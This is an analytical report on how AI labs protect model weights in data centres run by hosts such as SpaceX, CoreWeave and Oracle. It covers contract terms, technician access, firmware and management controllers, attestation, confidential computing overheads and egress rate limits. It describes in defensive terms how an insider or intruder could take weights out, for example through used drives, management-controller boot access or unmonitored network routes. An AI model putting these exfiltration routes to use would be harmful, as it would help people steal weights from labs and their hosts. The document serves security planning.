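The ordinary notice terms have changed since May. At first Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported payments of $1.25 billion a month to May 2029. Anthropic then enlarged the deal several times and disclosed the new terms in its own prospectus in October. Cape Fear Advisors compare the two sets of terms:

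| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest possible end | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic can therefore count on much less than the headline figure. From December 2026 through May 2027, it would pay at most about $18.6 billion (six months at $3.1 billion). After that, the deal continues only if both companies want it to.

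Security work is expensive for a lab whose host can end the contract at short notice. In the earlier example of a five-year contract, an upgrade cost the lab 1.15% of its rent. If the lab can rely on only six months, the same upgrade costs 11.5% of the rent it is sure to pay. The host might even give notice once the work is finished and keep the improved building. A lab with a contract like this should spend on protections it can take elsewhere, such as software and keys, or require the host to refund part of the cost if the host ends the contract early.

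A lab may also hesitate to complain. Suppose Anthropic found that SpaceX's technicians were ignoring an access rule. It could threaten to leave, which a customer with a take-or-pay contract usually can't do cheaply. But SpaceX could threaten to end the deal too, and the side that can replace the other more easily will get its way.

SpaceX told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could be used for SpaceX's own models. Musk also warned that he might pull it back if computing became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). Anthropic would find it harder to replace the capacity in early 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic has about $214 billion of commitments that are conditional or can still be terminated, and expects to pay nearly all of that money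 after September 2027. Much of the capacity that might replace Colossus will therefore arrive months after SpaceX can first give notice.

Anthropic's bargaining position could improve later. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and says this capacity costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. By then SpaceX may need Anthropic's money more than Anthropic needs Colossus, which would make it a better time to negotiate access and isolation, if Anthropic still wants to stay.

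### Leverage, or just a large order?

A lab can fill a building without an enormous contract. CoreWeave's data centres averaged roughly 20 megawatts each at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so 20 megawatts would run around 14,500 GPUs. At the price Anthropic agreed in May, that many GPUs would cost about $670 million a year. OpenAI's first CoreWeave contract was worth more than three times as much.

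This estimate is crude, since some of CoreWeave's sites are much larger than others and some were probably still filling up. But it suggests that a frontier lab's order will often take up a whole hall or building simply because of its size. The host may prefer this too. Training works best when the GPUs are close together on one fast network, and giving a building to one customer leaves the host with fewer tenants to keep apart.

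Colossus 1 looks like an extreme case of the same thing. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) argues that Anthropic chose SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because it wanted a larger and more concentrated block of capacity. SpaceX had such a block to spare. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. An analyst told Roytburg that Musk wouldn't want billions of dollars' worth of GPUs sitting idle. SpaceX had little reason to look for a second tenant when one lab would take all the capacity.

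Anthropic had some leverage because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted a well-known AI customer to show investors, much as CoreWeave had needed OpenAI in March 2025. But Anthropic was also desperate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned to grow tenfold in a year but was growing at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios.

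The host seems to have won the one disputed term whose history is public. Musk said that the short lease "was our request, not Anthropic's", according to Gizmodo. SpaceX also told the SEC that it had negotiated for the right to terminate because it wanted flexibility. Under the October terms, neither side can give notice before January, but this may not be an improvement for Anthropic. January is only about three months after the last amendments, and the original minimum was also three months, so the companies may simply have restarted that minimum period when Anthropic ordered more.

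Labs mostly get dedicated space by placing large orders. Bargaining power matters more for the kinds of dedication that don't come with size: a separate management plane, a rule that keeps the host's own AI researchers away from the servers, and a promise that the lab can stay long enough to make security work worthwhile. These require the host to commit staff or money, or give up some freedom, however many GPUs the lab rents. A lab whose order would fill the building anyway should not pay more for exclusivity, and should use its bargaining power to limit which people and systems can still get in.

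## Whose staff touch the machines

A lab with a building to itself still needs people inside every day, because servers fail and disks wear out. Under CoreWeave's published contracts, most of these people work for the host or its subcontractors.

### Jobs that need a person on site

| Job | What a dishonest worker could do |
|---|---|
| Guarding the doors | Let someone in, ignore an alarm or alter the entry log |
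| Running power and cooling | Shut down a training run, or enter areas close to the servers |
| Installing servers and cables | Add a hidden device, or tap a link between servers |
| Replacing failed parts | Open a server without arousing suspicion, then take a disk or attach something |
| Handling used drives | Keep a disk that still holds checkpoints and record it as destroyed |
| Updating firmware by hand | Load altered software that starts before the lab's own |

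A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so someone who steals a GPU doesn't get the model's weights. Disks keep their files without power, which makes used drives the easiest way to carry a model out of the building, unless the lab has encrypted them and kept the keys.

Repair technicians probably deserve the most attention, because they have a good reason to open servers every day. Engineers install most firmware updates remotely, but someone may have to connect to the server directly if an update fails. Guards have the least contact with the machines, but they can undermine every other control, and in a leased building they may work for the landlord.

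### What OpenAI's contract asks of CoreWeave's staff

CoreWeave must supply all the personnel needed to run OpenAI's bare metal service. Clause 2(c) makes it responsible for "smart hands", the technicians who repair servers and network equipment. Clause 2(a) requires staff with sufficient "experience, skills, and expertise", but these criteria would not screen out a competent spy.

The main text contains no rules on background checks or on supervising technicians, though the unpublished Security Standards may. The main text does require CoreWeave to bind people to confidentiality before they see OpenAI's confidential information, and to monitor its facilities for unauthorised entry. These duties offer little protection against an authorised technician who is willing to breach confidentiality.

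OpenAI has more influence over how repairs happen. Under clause 2(c), the two companies agree on a ticketing process and on how quickly CoreWeave must respond. A ticket could name the server, the faulty part, the technician and the time allowed, so any server opened without a ticket would stand out. The response times also affect security, because a technician who has to finish within an hour has a reason to skip checks.

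A lab might prefer to put security rules in the ticketing process because clause 2(c) mentions no extra fee. If CoreWeave classed an escort rule as a stricter security standard, OpenAI would have to pay for it as a new feature.

CoreWeave must normally give at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance that interrupts the service, or 24 hours if the work is critical. OpenAI can use that time to move weights off the affected servers or send someone to watch. CoreWeave may make ordinary repairs without such notice.

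If CoreWeave ends the contract because of OpenAI's breach, it must remove OpenAI's technology, configurations and confidential information from the servers before selling them or giving them to another customer. That clause doesn't cover a disk that fails during the contract, which is much more common.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of other suppliers

OpenAI and Microsoft both publish supplier security rules that include the kind of staff checks missing from the main text of the CoreWeave contract. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) apply to firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf, not to data centre hosts. Microsoft's rules are in version 12 of its Supplier Data Protection Requirements (2026).

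| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Identity, criminal records for up to seven years or longer where the law allows, sanctions lists, and past jobs and education where permitted | The supplier must confirm that the person it interviewed, hired and placed is the same person |
| Access | Only for people on an approved staffing plan; ends within one business day of their leaving | Supplier closes accounts within 48 hours of a worker's departure |
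| Devices | Managed by the supplier, which must be able to wipe them remotely | Managed solely by Microsoft if the worker uses a Microsoft login |
| Reporting an incident | Within 24 hours | As the contract or privacy law requires, or without undue delay, whichever is soonest |

OpenAI's rules for contractors would be demanding for a neocloud. A contractor must send OpenAI its staffing plan at least 15 days before the work starts and update it within 24 hours of any change. Without OpenAI's written approval, its staff may not provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time, so a technician could not repair OpenAI's servers on Monday and Meta's on Tuesday.

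OpenAI can also inspect these contractors' facilities, including consultancies' offices, on reasonable notice, and can demand proof that they have securely erased or destroyed old disks. The main text of its CoreWeave contract gives it no evident right to inspect the data halls that hold its model weights or to demand such proof, though the unpublished exhibits may.

The check that Microsoft requires suppliers to make on new staff seems to be aimed mainly at remote workers who use a false identity. Microsoft added it in April 2025, according to *Microsoft DPR v11* (2025), a guide by the auditing firm Schellman. The supplier must compare the worker's voice and appearance throughout hiring, and confirm that the worker's address matches their bank details and the delivery address for any equipment. The current version also requires regular live video contact with Microsoft. This is the only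 hiring check among the 63 requirements in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026). It would do little about a technician who uses their real name but has debts or a foreign paymaster.

Microsoft has been stricter about destroying data. In an earlier version of its rules, Microsoft (2024) told suppliers to "burn, pulverize, or shred" physical assets holding data that had to be destroyed, and to provide a certificate signed by a company officer if Microsoft had requested the destruction. Version 12 still requires suppliers to return or destroy data.

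Neither set of rules shows what a neocloud has agreed to. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave excludes any terms that come from a "vendor onboarding process" OpenAI requires CoreWeave to complete. OpenAI's general supplier rules would therefore bind CoreWeave only if the agreement, an exhibit or an order form included them.

Microsoft's rules are more likely to apply to a neocloud. *SSPA*, Microsoft's page about its supplier programme, says they cover every supplier that handles Microsoft's confidential data, including cloud providers. The rules probably cover CoreWeave and Nebius. The page also says that new suppliers cannot start work until they complete the compliance process. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) says suppliers who fail to provide evidence on request may now go into "Red Status", a sanction for non-compliance.

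But a supplier with a valid certificate for ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, can use it in place of the whole security section, including the identity check and the rules on accounts and devices. In the 2024 version, a supplier could also avoid a rule by citing a contract clause that overrode it.

### Lab employees at hosted sites

The best public evidence of lab staff at a hosted site comes from OpenAI's recruitment for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's job listing *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* requires the lead to be there five days a week as the "senior on-site technical authority". The lead diagnoses difficult hardware failures and coordinates repairs with Oracle's operations teams and the equipment makers. OpenAI has also advertised for a network technician in Abilene to inspect cables, test optical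 fibres and sometimes help with cabling alongside outside contractors.

OpenAI's *Site Operations Technician* describes a team that serves as the company's "on-site operational presence" at its campuses. The technicians walk the halls, help audit racks and equipment, coordinate vendors and assist with site access. OpenAI also wants people to design the physical protection, and its *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* covers standards for a "diverse portfolio" of data centres.

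These advertisements show which staff OpenAI wanted, but not how many it hired or what powers they have. Most of the duties concern keeping machines running rather than watching the people who repair them. Still, an employee who regularly checks the racks might notice a device that shouldn't be there. OpenAI seems to have obtained a permanent presence at Abilene alongside Oracle's technicians.

There seems to be no comparable public evidence for CoreWeave's sites, Nebius's data centre in Vineland or Colossus. A lab would have little reason to advertise such an arrangement, so the lack of evidence only weakly suggests that no lab has one.

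Anthropic has recruited for sites where it has more control. Its *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* post pays $405,000 a year and covers both sites that Anthropic owns and space in partners' data centres. The duties include managing the companies that supply guards. A second post, *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)*, covers campuses that Anthropic is building and will hand to an operating partner. Before a site opens, the lead checks that the operator has its staff and guards in place and has met its contractual security obligations, and can withhold security sign-off if it hasn't. A lab renting from a neocloud could also ask for this power.

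Even on its own sites, Anthropic relies on other companies' workers to follow instructions. Outside operators carry out the repair handoffs and work orders, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Data Center Security Engineer* that many of its safeguards "depend on procedural compliance rather than technical enforcement". It wants to build systems that give technicians physical access only when they have a valid work order, and that use sensors to detect when someone opens a server. Some of these controls are still manual steps. A lab that asks a neocloud for them today may be asking for something labs are still learning to build themselves.

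### What a lab can ask for

The costs and objections in this table are estimates of how a negotiation would probably go, since hosts and labs don't publish their discussions.

| Request | Main cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employees escort technicians | Wages and slower repairs | The host could miss its uptime targets; its insurer will ask who pays if an escort is injured or damages equipment |
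| Two people at every open server | More technicians on each shift | The host may struggle to staff nights and weekends |
| Cameras that the lab can view | Equipment, and people to review the footage | Other tenants may not want the lab to see their racks or staff |
| Names in advance and a right to refuse | Fewer available technicians | A worker whom the lab rejects may bring a claim against the host |
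| Lab employees replace the host's technicians | A full repair crew, with tools and spare parts | The host and its insurer will not want to guarantee equipment that others repair |

**Escorts.** Wages are a small part of the cost. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. OpenAI offered site technicians $157,000 to $221,000 a year, with a midpoint of $189,000. If benefits and other costs add 30%, the figures for the earlier example of a $12 billion, five-year contract are:

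- One post: 5 × $189,000 × 1.3 = about $1.2 million a year.
- Four escorts on duty at all times: about $4.9 million a year, or $25 million over five years.
- Share of the contract: about 0.2%.

Waiting for an escort can easily cost as much. Suppose 1% of the servers are out for repair at any time and a repair takes a day on average. If technicians wait five hours for an escort, another 0.2% of the cluster sits idle, which wastes $25 million of computing over the contract. A lab should therefore hire too many escorts rather than too few. The escorts also need enough training to recognise a part that doesn't belong in a server.

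CoreWeave's uptime targets are protected when OpenAI's security tests cause an outage, and the host will want the same protection when an escort causes a delay. The contract needs separate wording on insurance. CoreWeave covers OpenAI against other people's claims for injuries or property damage caused by CoreWeave's negligence, but it redacted the list of what OpenAI covers in return.

Two-person rules work best if the two people have different employers, because a spy then has to recruit someone at each company. Two colleagues from the same small night crew may be friends, or one may be the other's manager. The lab can limit the staffing cost by applying the rule only to storage, firmware and network equipment, and letting a single technician replace a fan or a power supply.

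Cameras let a lab watch technicians from its own offices, which suits hosts that don't want visitors. Other tenants have no reason to object if the lab has its own hall, and in a shared hall the host can point the cameras only at the lab's racks. But footage of a technician opening a server reveals little unless someone compares it with the repair tickets, and it may not show whether the new part is genuine.

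A lab could attach OpenAI's screening rules to its hosting contract and let the host certify that each technician has passed, so the host doesn't have to hand over anyone's criminal record. A right to reject specific people is harder to get, and OpenAI's right to approve subcontractors doesn't include one. CoreWeave has to cover claims that third parties bring against OpenAI over CoreWeave's hiring and staff transfers. If a technician lost a job because OpenAI objected and then sued OpenAI, CoreWeave might have to pay, so it has good reason to resist a veto that OpenAI could use without giving a reason.

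A lab could replace the host's technicians with its own, but a spy can bribe the lab's technicians too. The lab would also need people who can repair every type of server, and the host would still own the equipment and owe money on it. Anthropic plans to use an operating partner even on campuses it builds itself, which suggests that labs don't much want this work.

If a lab's cluster is big enough to keep a repair crew busy full-time, the host can assign named technicians to that lab alone at little extra cost. The lab can then vet a few dozen people instead of the host's whole workforce, and the crew won't carry one lab's secrets into another lab's hall. A lab with a smaller cluster would have to pay for the technicians' idle time.

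The lab's own employees could concentrate on used drives, taking each one from the technician and destroying it on site. The host may object that the manufacturer won't replace faulty drives under warranty unless it gets them back. The lab can resolve this by buying the drives.

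## Whose security stack runs the cluster

The security stack is meant to stop intruders who reach the servers over the network, which escorts and cameras can't do. On a rented server, the lab and the host usually each run part of it. The lab can take over some parts without the host's help but has to bargain for the rest.

### One server, from delivery to wiping

A new server arrives with firmware already on its motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives. The host normally checks that this firmware matches what the manufacturers released, often with automatic tools. NVIDIA designed its NCX Infra Controller, a program for companies that rent out bare-metal servers, to make a newly racked server usable without human intervention. If only the host checks the firmware, the lab has to take the host's word that it is clean.

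Most AI servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers describes how to use the BMC to open a remote console, attach virtual disks, choose what the server starts from and manage firmware. A host administrator with this access could start the server from their own software. To prevent this, the lab can turn on secure boot, which blocks any operating system the lab hasn't signed. This works only if the host can't change the setting or the signing keys without the lab noticing.

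A bare metal customer can easily control disk encryption, because its own operating system can encrypt files before writing them. If the host holds the keys instead, the host's administrators can read every checkpoint, and so can anyone who steals their passwords.

The lab shouldn't send its keys to a server until it has used attestation to check what the server is running. As the server starts, its chips record a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware, for each piece of firmware. According to NVIDIA, the GPU then opens a secure session with its driver and produces a signed report of the fingerprints. The lab compares these with the fingerprints of firmware versions it has approved. It should do this on its own machines, since a host that ran the comparison could approve a server that the lab would reject.

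A key broker, a service that holds the decryption keys, releases them only if the report passes. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model stays encrypted until then. The lab can therefore veto any server in the cluster, even if the host installed the firmware and controls the BMC, but only if the lab runs the broker itself. If the host updates the firmware without warning, the fingerprints stop matching and the lab pays for servers it can't use, so it needs advance notice of every update.

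The server can now decrypt the weights and copy them to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on an ordinary server the weights are then readable in main memory and on the links between chips. A bare metal customer runs the software that loads the weights, but the data may travel through network equipment that the host controls. The lab should encrypt the data before it reaches that equipment, or someone at the host could copy it.

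Once the server is running, the lab can log what happens in its operating system. The host has the logs from the management plane, which would show, for example, that someone opened a remote console. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for suspicious activity, but the main text doesn't entitle OpenAI to a live copy of the logs. A lab should ask for one and store it outside the host's systems, where an intruder at the host can't delete it.

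Either the lab or the host can also limit how fast data leaves the cluster. If the host's equipment enforces the limit, anyone who takes over that equipment can lift it. If the lab's equipment enforces it, the lab still has to make sure data can't leave by another route. The management network, which is easy to overlook, reaches every server and doesn't pass through the lab's gateway.

Finally, the server goes for repair or to another customer. If the lab encrypted the disks, it can make their data unreadable by destroying the keys, even if the host erases nothing. Otherwise, the lab has to trust the host's certificate that it wiped them. The lab should also remove the server from its broker's approved list so nobody can later use it to request keys.

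### What bare metal leaves with the host

A bare metal customer can install its own operating system, but the host usually still runs the BMC, the network equipment and the systems that start servers.

In CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service, for example, CoreWeave runs the data processing unit in each server. Its software on that unit also confirms that the server has joined the right customer's cluster, while the rack switches only forward packets. An intruder who controlled this software could move a server to a different network without touching the server's operating system.

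OpenAI rents a different service, and its contract doesn't specify who runs these components. But clause 3(c) forbids OpenAI from modifying any part of the "CoreWeave Systems", which include the hardware CoreWeave uses to provide the service. OpenAI could breach that clause by installing its own BMC firmware. The ban doesn't apply to the environment OpenAI deploys, so OpenAI could argue that its own firmware is part of that environment. It would be safer to get permission in the order form, which overrides the main text.

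A lab that wants to control the management plane as well as the operating system has to ask for four things. The fallbacks in this table are suggestions, not terms from a known contract.

| Request | What the contract should provide | Fallback if the host refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own firmware images | The host installs only versions the lab has built or approved | Notice of every update, and attestation against the lab's list |
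| The lab's own keys | The lab holds the keys for boot, disks and weights, and the host keeps no copy | Keep the most valuable models off the cluster |
| Control of the BMCs | The lab holds the administrator accounts; the host gets temporary access for each repair | A live copy of every BMC log, and an alert when anyone logs in |
| The lab's own network equipment | The lab owns or configures the switches, data processing units and gateways | Encryption on the servers, and a lab gateway at every known exit |

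"Own firmware" will often mean a version the lab chose rather than wrote, because many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The lab can still refuse an update it hasn't tested.

A lab should need the least leverage to get the keys, because a bare metal host can do almost all its work without them and so has little reason to object. The BMCs and the network are harder to get because the host uses them every day.

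### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running, which disk encryption doesn't do. The server's processor encrypts the memory that holds the lab's work, using keys that the host's software never has. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the chips encrypt the data they send each other. Together with attestation, this should keep out a host administrator who has full control of the surrounding software.

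Confidential computing reached GPUs only in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and at first it suited small groups of chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system now protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit. Nvidia also offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" arrangement, in which the lab operates and verifies the environment itself without having to trust the infrastructure provider. VentureBeat argues that customers can now verify security cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers.

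#### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The last column applies their results to the earlier example of a $12 billion contract, assuming the lab used the whole cluster for that kind of work.

| Work | Capacity lost | Value over a $12 billion contract |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% | $180 million |
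| Serving it on eight GPUs | About 3% | $360 million |
| Serving it on eight GPUs, with short replies | About 14% | $1.7 billion |
| Serving a small model on one GPU, with unmodified software | 35% to 39% | $4.2 billion to $4.7 billion |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% | $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion |

With the protection on, the GPUs calculate as fast as before, but sending instructions and data between chips takes longer. Each instruction to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and a model needs many instructions for every token it produces. In a test that sent 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When the software combined the instructions into a single batch, each step took 1.04 times as long. This is why Asad and Grunseid could bring the loss on one GPU below 1% by improving the software.

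Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Training involves much more of that traffic than writing a long reply does. Running a model on fewer GPUs also reduces the overhead. On four GPUs, the model kept 94% of its eight-GPU speed, and the protection added about half as much overhead.

Other results for serving models are broadly similar. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance. On the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in speed between running with and without the protection. With it on, the larger of two models could also reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

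The training figure is probably too low for a frontier lab, which trains on thousands of servers. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to go through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead this adds. They expect a new standard for secure device connections to remove the detour once hardware supports it. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists attestation, key management and secure links as problems researchers still need to solve for clusters.

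Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling because the measurements could leak protected data. A team trying to speed up a training run may find that hard to accept.

Confidential computing currently suits serving better than training. That is still useful, because serving exposes the weights for longer. At a 1.5% loss of computing capacity, it costs the lab more than the $138 million upgrade in the earlier example. The lab doesn't pay this cost to the host, so the two don't have to agree on a price, but the lab still needs the host to supply hardware and firmware that support the feature.

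#### What physical access changes

In October 2025 academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack on confidential computing. SecurityWeek reported that someone with physical access to a server could use it to defeat the latest protections in Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those processors, so the researchers could also break GPU attestation.

The chipmakers had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers them out of scope. Intel's list of affected processors includes the family that Asad and Grunseid used. Vera Rubin racks use Nvidia's own processors, so the 2025 results don't establish how well those racks would resist such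 attacks.

This limitation matters more in a rented building than in the lab's own, because the people with physical access work for someone else. A lab can use attestation to check which firmware a server reports, but not to see who is near the machine. If an attacker can fake the report, the lab's broker will send the keys to an untrustworthy server. Confidential computing therefore works best against remote intruders and the host's administrators, and a lab that relies on it still needs escorts and cameras to watch the technicians. Confidential computing also can't stop a host from switching the servers off.

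VentureBeat's argument is therefore only partly right. A lab can replace some contractual promises about software with cryptographic checks, but those checks still depend on promises about who may open the server.

### What labs say about their own stacks

OpenAI set out much of this programme before it rented from CoreWeave directly. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six measures. The most relevant to hosts were:

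- GPUs that the lab can attest, with weights that only authorised GPUs can decrypt;
- networks that let AI systems work cut off from the internet, with similar protection for management networks;
- controls that keep unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians away from the weights.

It also suggested researching remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. OpenAI presented these measures as goals that needed more research. It called confidential computing for GPUs "still nascent" and expected it to have flaws, as the versions for ordinary processors had. A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described in general terms how the company protected its training supercomputers.

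The main text of OpenAI's 2025 contract with CoreWeave mentions neither attestation nor a separate management network, though the unpublished Security Standards might. OpenAI has kept working on such protections, and has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align internal and external partners' hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". The advertisement suggests that OpenAI has a list of requirements for partners, but not that any neocloud has accepted it. OpenAI also promises monitoring and auditing at partner sites abroad to enforce its rule that nobody gets access without its approval.

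Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security measures, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and allowing only approved programs to run on employees' devices. It also announces early limits on how fast data can leave the places where weights are stored. Anthropic expected to make these limits low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to copy a model before someone noticed.

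The method works because weights are much bigger than the text a model produces. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes:

- Over one uncapped link of 400 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in 40 seconds.
- A cluster that writes a million tokens per second sends out about 4 megabytes per second, at four bytes per token. With a cap at that rate, copying the weights would take almost six days, and users would get no replies in the meantime.
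- A thief who used only 5% of the capacity, to avoid attention, would need about 116 days.

Images and video need a much higher cap, which weakens the protection. Labs also need a separate, faster route for copying weights between sites, and it should open only when several people approve. At a rented site, the lab has to know about every cable that leaves the cluster, so this control depends on the host's records as well as the lab's software.

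Anthropic has also studied how to hide a model from the company running the servers. Its *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes two ways to protect a model on AI chips. One uses protection built into the chip, and the other extends a protected area on the ordinary processor to a chip that may not have its own. Anthropic needs to consider both because it runs its models on several makers' chips. As elsiejang1 argues, weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. Strong protection on Nvidia GPUs at a neocloud does not protect a second copy on less secure hardware elsewhere.

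*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams at the companies hosting them, but probably couldn't. The post was mainly about Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and it addressed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. A neocloud has fewer experts to spare than Google, but its staff can reach the hardware just as easily.

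Neither lab seems to have published who controls the firmware, BMCs or network equipment at any neocloud site it uses.

### Microsoft's software on other companies' machines

IREN, a neocloud that began in bitcoin mining, signed a $9.7 billion, five-year contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with GPUs in Childress, Texas. In the analyst call transcribed in MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), chief commercial officer Kent Draper said that customers "like a Microsoft" want bare metal so that they can run their own orchestration platform, the software that assigns work to servers. He said IREN had seen no material demand for anything else.

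Its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said on the same call that IREN controls "the entire stack from the substation all the way down to the GPU". The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft probably runs the operating system and everything above it, while IREN runs the hardware. But the executives didn't explain who controls the layer in between, including firmware and BMCs. Microsoft has the money and expertise to ask for control of that layer, so the executives may have left this out because of the confidentiality terms that Roberts mentioned.

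ABI Research's *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads* reports that Nebius provides Microsoft's own AI team with mostly dedicated bare metal in Vineland. Nebius normally uses virtual machines, even though it doesn't split a GPU server between customers, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. If both are right, Microsoft got Nebius to leave out the virtualization layer that most Nebius customers accept.

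*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) explains that Microsoft also resells rented GPUs, either as bare metal or as model access through its Foundry service. ABI Research describes a similar chain in which CoreWeave supplies machines that OpenAI uses through Google's platform. A lab at the end of such a chain may control the operating system while one company runs the network and another runs the BMCs. The lab should ask its direct supplier which company controls each layer, and get the same limits on access from both.

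### The host's case for keeping some control

Hosts have good reasons to keep control of the management plane, starting with repairs. SemiAnalysis explains that bare metal servers are slower to swap than virtual machines because the operating system has to change between customers. CoreWeave built its own control software to find and replace broken servers quickly. If each customer brought different firmware and tools, the host's staff would have to learn a new system for every cluster.

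Liquid cooling adds to this argument. CoreWeave's rack manager for Vera Rubin systems monitors for leaks and controls the valves and power. The company wants every rack to be a "managed cloud resource rather than a custom one-off hardware installation". If a lab locked the host out of these controls, a small leak might ruin a rack that the host still owes money on.

A manufacturer may also refuse to replace a GPU under warranty if the customer installed firmware that the manufacturer hasn't approved. The host would want its uptime targets to exclude failures caused by the lab's firmware.

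A host also has to protect its other customers. One principle behind NVIDIA's NCX Infra Controller is that "the machine is untrustworthy", so the host should assume a customer's server could turn hostile. In NVIDIA's guide for this kind of bare metal service, the host manages the data processing unit through that unit's own baseboard management controller (BMC). A newer design, BlueField Astra, puts control of the whole network in the data processing unit, which NVIDIA says prevents tenants from bypassing or changing the host's rules. These products make it easier for a host to rent out bare metal safely, but they do it by denying the customer control of the network.

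The lab would do best to ask for split control of the cluster rather than full control. The host can keep control of the valves, power and sensors, none of which reveal weights, although detailed power readings do show when the lab is busy. It can have access to a BMC only while a repair ticket is open. The lab can choose firmware from the versions the manufacturer supports, which should preserve the warranty. The host can install it, and the lab's broker can withhold keys from any server with the wrong version. Neither company can then change the firmware on a working server without the other finding out.

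The argument about other customers is much weaker if the lab has a separate network, because a hostile server there can't reach other customers' servers. But it can still reach the internet, and after the Hugging Face break-in a host may insist on some way to stop it. The lab could offer the host a switch on the outside connection that can cut the cluster off but can't read or redirect its traffic. A host that misused the switch could interrupt the lab's service, so the contract would need to define an emergency and require immediate notice. The switch would still be a smaller risk than letting the host keep the whole management plane for emergencies.

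## Sites with several companies: Abilene and Anthropic Direct

A lab and its host can divide control of a cluster in a single contract if the host also runs the building. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, dividing control takes at least two contracts. OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, and Oracle leases the buildings from a venture that the neocloud Crusoe set up with investors. If Crusoe admits an unauthorized person to the site, OpenAI can complain to Oracle, but it has no known contract with Crusoe.

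### Who does what at Abilene

In October 2024, Crusoe announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to pay for the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe designs, builds and operates them, and funds run by the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure sponsor the project. A tenant that Crusoe described only as a large "Fortune 100" cloud company had already leased all the space. According to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, the tenant is Oracle, which leases the site from Crusoe, a co-owner, operates it and rents the computing to OpenAI.

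Crusoe and Oracle can both be the "operator" because Crusoe runs the building and Oracle runs the cloud inside it. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and by September the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud, according to Crusoe (2025).

| What | Who controls it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and guards | Probably Crusoe | Crusoe operates the data centre, but nobody seems to have said who employs the guards |
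| Power and cooling | Crusoe | Crusoe designs, builds and operates the buildings |
| Servers | Oracle | Crusoe reports that Oracle delivered the racks |
| Management plane | Oracle, presumably | Crusoe reports that the site runs on Oracle's cloud |
| Training and serving software | OpenAI, presumably | Sacra describes OpenAI as renting computing from Oracle |

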